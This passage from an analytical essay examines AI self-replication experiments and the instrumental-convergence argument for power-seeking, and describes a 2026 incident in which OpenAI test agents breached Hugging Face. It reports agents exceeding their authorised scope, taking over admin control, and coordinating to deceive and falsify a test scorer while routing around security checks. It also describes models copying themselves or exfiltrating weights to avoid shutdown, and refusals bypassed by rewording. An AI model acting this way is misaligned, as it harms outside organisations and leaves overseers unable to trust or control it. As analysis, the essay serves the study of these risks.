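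In one experiment, researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, on weak hardware by splitting it across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware.

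The other was spreading through a network. The team used eight emulated Android devices, which are programs that imitate real ones, and left access to each one open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it was too large for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device it reached. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

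So a large model distributed a small one that could not have continued the process. According to the French-language outlet La Nouvelle Tribune, Anthropic called its result an upper bound on real-world success because breaking in was trivial in the experiment. The company also wrote that the smallest model able to do the whole job is still larger than the largest one that cheap devices can run.

The Czech news site Volný also highlights that when Qwen3.5-9B passed notes on its experience from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up the software rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. The weights did not change, so later copies improved only because they inherited the notes. Von Neumann wanted self-reproducing machines to be able to pass on changes, and such notes would let an AI do so without the random mutation and selection that a virus depends on. However,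 the measured gain was in setup, not in completing the whole cycle.

Volný also gives times that suggest slow growth. Setting up the software took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. A copy of the larger model working on one new host at a time could produce a new copy every three to six days at best, whereas the Palisade chain took less than an hour per copy.

Anthropic estimated how much computing power such a population would have, using the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them Android TV boxes. A fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies, or one for every 15 devices. The fleet's combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips that data centres use for AI. One copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in the Palisade experiments needed two H100s. At the rental prices Air and colleagues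 give, 40 would cost $100 to $160 an hour. The fleet would be hard to switch off because it would be spread over so many homes, but anyone with a modest budget could rent the same computing power.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's estimate that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights will follow soon after. The estimate for small models would be correct if one completed the whole cycle by then on hardware of this kind, without help from a larger model. Volný notes that Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated a replicator spreading among real consumer devices, and La Nouvelle Tribune still describes the danger as theoretical.

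### What security experts made of the results

Some security experts were unimpressed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, he called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". The charge of exaggeration fits the warning about the coming months better than the experiments, whose limits Anthropic acknowledged.

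Other critics argued that models are too big to move efficiently, and that hijacked devices could not supply enough computing power. The Palisade agents repeatedly moved a model of about 119 gigabytes, but between servers equipped for such work. Anthropic's figures mostly support the critics on computing power, at least for household devices. A replicator could escape this limit by breaking into data centres, as Anthropic warned, but The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not demonstrate this.

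Large files also make a replicator easier to notice. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic points out that transfers of several gigabytes and unusual traffic between machines would reveal a worm, and that a worm would have to spread more slowly to avoid detection. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, but say that their agents moved the files in several ways, that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

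The comparison with 10 days is a little unfair, because that figure covers intrusions of all kinds, including many that barely slow a machine down. A large model would take up most of an expensive processor that its owner is paying to use for something else. People noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded the machines it infected, and an AI that needs two H100s would have a similar problem.

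Air and colleagues concede that their targets were artificial, but they respond that other work shows models getting better at breaking in and that their own work concerns what happens afterwards. Anthropic's emulated devices were artificial too, but Volný points out that some of the real devices in the Kimwolf network had the same unprotected entry point. That part of the test was therefore fairly realistic for cheap TV boxes, while the large model on a separate server was less realistic.

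Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, accepted the Palisade study's results but thought them less novel than they sounded. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, he described what the study showed as "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". The description is accurate, but the proliferation argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Morris's worm could infect only the two types of computer he had written it for, while a worm with a planner might find a way into others. The Palisade agents did this on a small scale, exploiting a different flaw at each step of the chain.

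Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Global News that nobody yet knows how likely autonomous proliferation is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The likelihood depends partly on whether an AI would try to spread on its own.

### Whether AI systems try to copy themselves

The agents in these experiments copied themselves because people told them to, as BGR stressed about the early Fudan experiment. Pan and colleagues also tested an agent without explicitly instructing it to replicate. While working on an unrelated task, the agent learned that people intended to shut it down, and in some cases it copied itself to another device. In another of their scenarios, the agent also avoided shutdown, but the researchers had instructed it to, so that result is again evidence of capability.

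Other evidence on models' tendency to replicate seems to conflict. According to Air and colleagues, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster, a group of computers managed together. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though capability rose sharply over the same years.

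Both findings can be true, because pressure gives an agent a reason to make copies. Cluster administrators routinely start extra copies of a program when demand is heavy, and an agent that does the same may simply be trying to finish its work. Its copies also stay on machines the operator controls. The result still matters for premise 3, the claim that one misaligned AGI is enough for a catastrophe, because an agent that copies itself to solve one problem might do so to solve another, such as an impending shutdown.

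A study by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) comes closer to an escape. After training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, Claude 3 Opus tried to send its own weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. The difference suggests that the model was responding largely to the situation the researchers had constructed and had no general drive to spread.

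Refusals are also evidence about propensity. In the 1,153 runs that Air and colleagues list, the models refused 517 times, often because they classed the task as unauthorised access. The refusals were inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Rewording the task as an exercise or a safety test could prevent a refusal, and anyone who has an open-weight model can remove its refusals by further training. Refusals therefore offer little protection against a person who wants to release a self-replicating AI.

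The proliferation argument, however, is mainly about a careless builder, who would never order an AI to spread. It therefore depends on an AGI deciding to copy itself because copies would serve its aims. Present models have done this only in a few constructed situations, and AISI found no other sign of it in its evaluations. Air and colleagues nevertheless expect models to become more inclined to copy themselves as companies train agents for longer tasks, because an agent cannot finish its work if someone switches it off.

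## Autonomy, strategic agency and the pursuit of resources

Since at least 2008, long before the Palisade experiments, researchers have argued that almost any goal would give a capable AI reasons to keep running and to gather resources. An agent cannot finish its work if someone switches it off. The argument applies only to systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, so it does not cover every dangerous machine.

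Autonomy, the ability to choose and carry out steps without human direction or approval, is a matter of degree. Strategic agency means pursuing a goal by planning, modelling opponents and changing the plan when they respond. A robot vacuum cleaner that works alone has some autonomy but lacks strategic agency, because it treats a person blocking its path the same way it treats a chair. A chess program that advises a player in a game by post has strategic agency without autonomy. It plans against the opponent's best replies and revises the plan after every move, but the player decides whether to send each move it suggests.

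### Scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role and illustrates each with the same agent and the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
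|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent helps with searches and summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it needs something such as a password, or approval for a consequential action |
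| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level, so its autonomy can change while its capability stays the same. Levels 4 and 5 may also be more alike than they appear. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval before it can earn money poses similar risks to one that needs none. They also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

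Their proposed test separates autonomy from capability less than their definition does. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then gradually adds help until it succeeds often enough, and the amount of help needed determines the level. An incompetent agent would therefore miss level 5 even if it had been designed to run without any user involvement.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate the autonomy of AI agents on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from A.0, where the system can act only as someone dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. They rate efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality separately. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets A.3 for autonomy but only E.1 out of E.5 for efficacy, because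 it can affect nothing except a game. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4 and E.4.

Neither scale measures strategic agency. AlphaGo plans against an opponent better than any human player does, yet its rating for goal complexity is lower than the car's because it pursues a single aim. A rating for autonomy also depends on what counts as the task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although a landmine needs no human involvement once it is buried. The landmine ranks low on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale only because it performs a single automated task.

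A landmine is automated but not autonomous. An automated machine performs a step that a person would otherwise perform, while an autonomous one also chooses among steps. Engineers had scales for grading automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment.

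Intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, is also different from autonomy. A brilliant adviser that only answers questions is more intelligent than a robot vacuum cleaner but less autonomous. Neither autonomy nor strategic agency requires consciousness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a robot may cross a room and do complicated work there without having beliefs like a person's. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite an argument that current language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Even if that argument is wrong, a model that plans for what its opponents might do has strategic agency.

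### Six test cases

| Case | Who chooses the goal | Who chooses the steps | What happens when someone resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | The people who lay it | Its designers, who gave it one step | It behaves as before |
| Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation | Soviet leaders | Its designers, with officers making the last decision | It follows conditions set in advance |
| Homing missile | The person who fires it | Its designers set the steering rule, and the missile calculates each turn | It follows an aircraft that turns away, but a decoy may fool it |
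| Virus | Nobody | Nobody, since chemistry determines them | One virus particle behaves as before, though the population may evolve |
| Company | Owners and directors | Managers and staff | It may negotiate, go to court, lobby or move elsewhere |
| Software agent on a week-long task | The user | Mostly the agent | It may ask for help, stop or look for another way |

A landmine can kill someone decades after the war in which soldiers laid it, without anyone approving the explosion. Some mines also explode when a deminer lifts them. Their designers planned this response to resistance in advance, and a deminer who knows the mechanism can defeat every mine of that type in the same way.

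The Soviet system Perimeter entered service in the 1980s and was meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. By most published accounts, the leaders had to activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the missile forces. Accounts differ on how much of this could happen without the officers. In every version, Perimeter had no strategic agency, yet it could have helped to kill hundreds of millions of people. Its designers had planned for the killing of the leaders, but the system could not have devised a response to any other kind of resistance.

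The homing missile is a harder case because it reacts to its opponent, correcting its course many times a second as the pilot turns. But it has no model of the pilot, and it applies the same rule to a burning flare if the flare looks enough like an engine. Engineers can build seekers that ignore flares, and pilots can then look for new ways to fool them, so the strategic contest is between engineers and pilots. A virus is even further from strategic agency, since nothing in it represents a goal or an opponent.

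A company has strategic agency, and philosophers who study group agency treat corporate boards as possible agents in their own right. But a company is not autonomous in the sense used here, because people direct every part of it. Its employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and courts can punish its directors.

Only the software agent could combine the two properties without relying on people. Suppose a user asks for a market study within a week, and the agent finds that a database it needs is locked with a password. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a level 4 agent asks the user for the password, while a level 5 agent keeps trying solutions or changes its approach. Getting around the lock doesn't require a model of an opponent. But if the database's owner notices and closes one route after another, an agent that predicts what the owner will do next has strategic agency.

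Feng and colleagues give the user an emergency off-switch even at level 5. The argument about goals and resources implies that an agent with strategic agency might interfere with it.

### Why a chess robot might resist its owner

Resource acquisition means gaining money, computing power, access or human help that widens what a system can do. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources. His reasoning, which he summarised in a talk on the paper published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), can be put as four premises.

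1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. A powerful enough system can improve itself, and will do so because improvements help with its goal from then on.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a self-improving system will remove them and come to act as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes.
4. Under almost any utility function, shutdown, a change to the function or a lack of resources leads to a lower expected score.

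Therefore, the system will protect itself and its goals, and will acquire resources, unless its designers explicitly counteract these tendencies.

To support premise 3, Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Competitors can exploit this kind of inconsistency, so an AI examining its own design would have a reason to remove it.

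Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs will redesign themselves into perfect maximisers.

1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
2. Certain intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
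3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.

Therefore, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these intermediate aims, whatever their final goals. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

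Omohundro's example is a chess robot. Suppose the robot values only the number of games it plays, and it plays ten a day. Its owner plans to switch it off in 30 days, so it will play another 300 games if it cooperates. It could instead try to disable the switch. If it succeeds, it will run for ten years and play about 36,500 games, but if it fails, the owner will unplug it at once and it will play none. With an even chance of success, a robot that tries will play about 18,250 games on average. Trying leads to more games on average than cooperating whenever the chance of success is above 300/36,500, or about 0.8 per cent.

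A chess-playing robot also has a reason to take a second computer, because it could then play twice as many games. Omohundro expected such a robot to break into other machines and copy itself, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It could do all this without fearing death or being hostile towards its owner.

The result depends on the goal. A robot that values only today's games gains nothing by disabling a switch that its owner will use next month. Bostrom considers an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. Even this AI might acquire more resources to keep checking its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain. But it would do so only as long as the checks had no relevant downside and no other action had a greater expected benefit, and a small risk of provoking its owner could outweigh a tiny gain in certainty.

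### Objections to the premises

One objection is that a chess program could not consider disabling its off switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its designers gave it. An ordinary chess program searches legal moves, and "disable the switch" is not a legal move, however much computing power the program has. This argument works well for chess programs but is much weaker for an agent that can write and run code, because its possible actions may include starting processes, renting servers and changing the settings that allow someone to stop it.

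Bostrom himself weakens Omohundro's third premise by noting that an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and that removing them takes effort. He adds that rivals of similar power may leave an agent nothing to take, and that an agent without easy ways to gain or use resources may do better not to pursue them.

Unlike people, software can be copied exactly. Bostrom thinks that an agent able to copy itself need not care much about preserving any particular instance, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. An owner who switches off the original may then meet no resistance, because a copy is running elsewhere.

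The claim that agents will protect their goals has also met criticism. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. They may be right about what rationality requires. But an agent that compares actions by their predicted effects on its present goal will still score a change of goal badly before the change happens, and that is enough for it to resist.

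### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument mathematically. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's actions move it among a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. A reward function *R* assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

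They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the highest discounted reward that an agent can expect when it starts from *s*, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and has no control over that reward. A state therefore has high power if an agent there could do well under many reward functions.

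A small example illustrates the main result. An agent can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or reach any of three other states and stay there. It maximises only its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the assignments.

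The theorem generalises this count. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and prove that at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as the smaller one. This is what "most reward functions" means in their paper. Since an agent in a terminal shutdown state can reach no other state, agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

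The proof covers optimal policies in finite environments, but trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so counting all the shuffled versions equally does not give the probability that a real system will seek power.

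An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment with random rewards in which one action leads to a state with power of 3/4 and is optimal a third of the time, while another leads to a state with power of 2/3 and is optimal two thirds of the time. The example shows that the theorem isn't true by definition, but also that one cannot predict an agent's choice just by finding the most powerful state.

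### Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine what an agent would choose if its desires were random, and finds some biases, including a weak one towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose the value of every outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an agent must choose between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others. The coin toss is the best option only 29 per cent of the time, because its value is an average and averages are rarely extreme.

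Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and another towards choices that leave more options open later. He finds no bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. A defender of the prediction can reply that survival and resources usually leave more options open, so the second bias would often favour them. The strength of this effect would depend on the options the agent has.

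Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Most usefully for the present question, he splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals and the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. The first can be true without the second. A stolen car would help many people get what they want, but most never think of stealing one, and others reject the idea because they care about the owner or fear prison.

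*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also questions the first claim, because the claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The paper examines two existing accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence.

Even an AI that wanted power might not want it enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with states, which seek power without wiping out all their competitors, perhaps partly because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Bostrom's imagined AI that values only the decimals of pi has no such concern. The comparison with states is only partly reassuring, because states also face rivals that can hit back. The behavior of an AI with a slight preference for power will depend on how much it expects to lose by seeking it.

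Defenders can give a better reply by considering how companies train agents instead of assuming random goals. Companies want agents that complete long and ambitious tasks, for which money, computing power and uninterrupted operation are especially useful. If training instils an unintended aim, it may well also instil the persistence that the tasks required. This makes power-seeking more likely than a random draw of goals would suggest, although the same companies also train their agents to respect limits, which makes it less likely. Omohundro allowed for such efforts when he defined drives as tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, which a careless builder is the least likely to do well.

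### How many misaligned systems must seek power

Premise 3 of the proliferation argument is that one misaligned AGI is enough for a catastrophe. Read strictly, this is true only if every misaligned AGI would seek power. That is very hard to defend, since an AGI could be misaligned because it flatters its users or abandons difficult work too soon. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that any superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone, which depends on something close to the strict reading.

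Others can make the argument with a weaker premise. Suppose that only a share *r* of misaligned AGIs would both seek power without regard for people and be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If *p* is each builder's chance of producing a misaligned AGI, its chance of causing a catastrophe is then *pr*, and the chance of at least one catastrophe among *n* builders is 1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*. With *p* still at 5 per cent and *r* at 20 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent for five builders and 40 per cent for fifty, compared with 23 and 92 per cent under the earlier formula.

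So the argument can hold even if most misaligned systems are harmless, provided that many builders go ahead, but it needs more than the mere possibility that one careless builder's AGI would seek power. If *r* were one in ten thousand, the chance with fifty builders would be about 0.025 per cent, and a pivotal act such as destroying the world's GPUs could easily do more harm than it prevented.

Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms therefore weaken the strict version most. Applied to the weaker version, they remove a reason to think that *r* is high but don't show that it is low. The formula again treats the builders as independent. If they are not, most of their misaligned AGIs might seek power, in which case the danger arrives with the first few careless builders. Or hardly any might, in which case fifty builders may be little more dangerous than five.

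## What AI agents did without permission in 2026

In 2026, developers and outside investigators described in detail what current AI agents did when nobody was directing them. Some agents broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody has measured, though, what share of misaligned AGIs would seek power.

### How long agents can work

An agent that fails at long tasks cannot carry out a long plan. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time, and takes the horizon as the point where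 the curve crosses 50 per cent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, presumably because estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that it fails, and a model this capable fails few. METR had added no newer model by early September.

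According to METR, the horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent only a few. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. A long horizon is therefore good evidence of technical capability but weak evidence of strategic agency, which involves opponents who respond.

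### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked alone for days and used the time to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

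In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access. The agents could still install software through a shared internal service. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be solved in the intended way.

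Agents had been misusing the shared service since the spring. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the service, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed part of this activity. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The company resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the notes.

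OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 8 July some had found a new way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 eventually used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days on joint projects to deceive that check. OpenAI ran no such check, and METR says the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

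The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. On 10 July an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next day others broke into the company's servers, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been active on the board for some hours. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

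The attack then lost most of its force, and nobody has explained why. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that day every leading coordinator that METR identified had stopped. METR thinks an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. It did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

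OpenAI did not find evidence connecting the attack with its own agents until 20 July, when an alert about a different incident led to the discovery. In that incident, on 19 July, agents broke out of their environment and into OpenAI's own research systems. Some ran on a different internal model and regained administrator control using files that earlier agents had left behind.

### What the agents were trying to do

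METR concluded that most of the attackers were trying to learn how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 per cent it was the main motive. Roughly 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two accounts overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain both kinds of information, but METR's explains why agents kept looking after they had their flags.

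These percentages are uncertain. METR had too much material to read, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and did not carefully check how they classified the motives. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, though only about 5 per cent of the agents ran on it. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

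Both reports are clearer that the agents exceeded their task. Their instructions were to use only the intended flaw. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, one agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

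Some of the behaviour fits poorly with the simple prediction that agents protect themselves. Agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Many thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that did not help their own tasks, and one whose budget was running low passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more time, which let its project continue without any copying of weights.

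The agents also showed some strategic agency, mostly directed at the imaginary check. They predicted what the scorer would look for and developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, agents successfully tested such falsification on a small scale. When automated security checks blocked them, agents looked for ways around the checks. METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people, although it could not rule out stronger examples. After Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents waited for it to return.

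### Four questions about each case

Other organisations reported unauthorised actions too. The UK's AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR's Frontier Risk Report on early 2026 had already found that agents often broke constraints on hard tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents.

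The table separates the stages of the OpenAI case because the answers differ by stage. A dash means that the AISI and Anthropic figures alone do not answer the question.

| Case | Did the system copy itself? | Did it gain resources? | Did it act against instructions? | Did people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | No report of it | Internet access and the use of exposed Hugging Face accounts | It got around limits on internet access | Not at first, although one team noticed |
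| OpenAI's shared software service, 26 June to 5 July | No report of it | Administrator control of the service | It went well outside its task | Yes, but only after a crash |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July | No report of it | Login details, outside computers, private data and administrator access | Yes, and agents often acknowledged this | Partly; many agents had already stopped |
| OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | No report of it | Administrator access to cloud systems | It broke out of its environment | Yes, after an alert |
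| AISI's tests | – | – | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | – |
| Anthropic's tests | – | Access to three organisations' systems | It breached real organisations, in misconfigured tests | – |

The first column matters most for the comparison with a pathogen. There were many agents at OpenAI because the company had launched tens of thousands of them. On Hugging Face's workers, the agents installed a small program that fetched their commands and returned the results. The program contained no model, so it could not have planned anything once the agents stopped.

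The same distinction applies to Anthropic's multi-agent study of August 2026. An agent that writes self-copying software has made something like the Morris worm rather than a copy of itself. The agent's developer can still switch it off, which leaves a worm that cannot change its plan.

Still, the events of 19 July show that removing the running agents may not be enough. Files left by earlier agents were useful to later ones, and OpenAI kept launching new agents that could find them. In terms of the growth model described earlier, OpenAI itself was supplying the new copies.

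### A warning or a badly run test

One can read the attack as an early example of the kind of agent that defenders of the proliferation argument fear. OpenAI calls it the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Nobody told the agents to obtain passwords or outside computers, but they did so because it helped with their goal, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. In METR's sample of 100 attackers, 66 expressed a general interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials.

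On the other reading, OpenAI gave persistent systems impossible tasks, removed their safeguards and left them a way to communicate. Its report describes an "outlier scenario" that needed an unusual combination of causes. The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up only 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that using the harness and standing instructions from its public products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

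The set-up clearly mattered, but so did training. OpenAI's review found that the research model's attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had become more common during part of its training. Agents had sometimes completed tasks this way and been rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour. Repairing the impossible tasks would have removed one occasion for it, but the model would still have had the tendency.

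An agent that breaks into a company to get a test score is misaligned in the sense used here, because its builders would have rejected the aim of deceiving the scorer. The agents' lack of malice in pursuing an assigned task is not much of a defence, since the same was true of Omohundro's chess robot.

The better reason to doubt that these agents resemble the feared AGI is their narrow aims. An agent trying to raise its score on one test has little reason to hold on to power after the test ends. The agents were also less effective than the scale of the attack suggests. OpenAI writes that the collective completed its objectives, but METR found that by 13 July the collective had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer, which was the main purpose of its largest projects. All the agents also depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. The incident therefore makes it more plausible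 that an AGI would gather resources without permission, but adds little support for the idea that one could survive its developer's attempts to remove it.

The Hugging Face breach gives more support to premise 2 of the proliferation argument, that some builder will produce a misaligned AGI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Without that system, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public statement and took four more days to suspect its own agents. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the agents' family of research models, but six days later they found another version still in use.

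## Possession, use and accident

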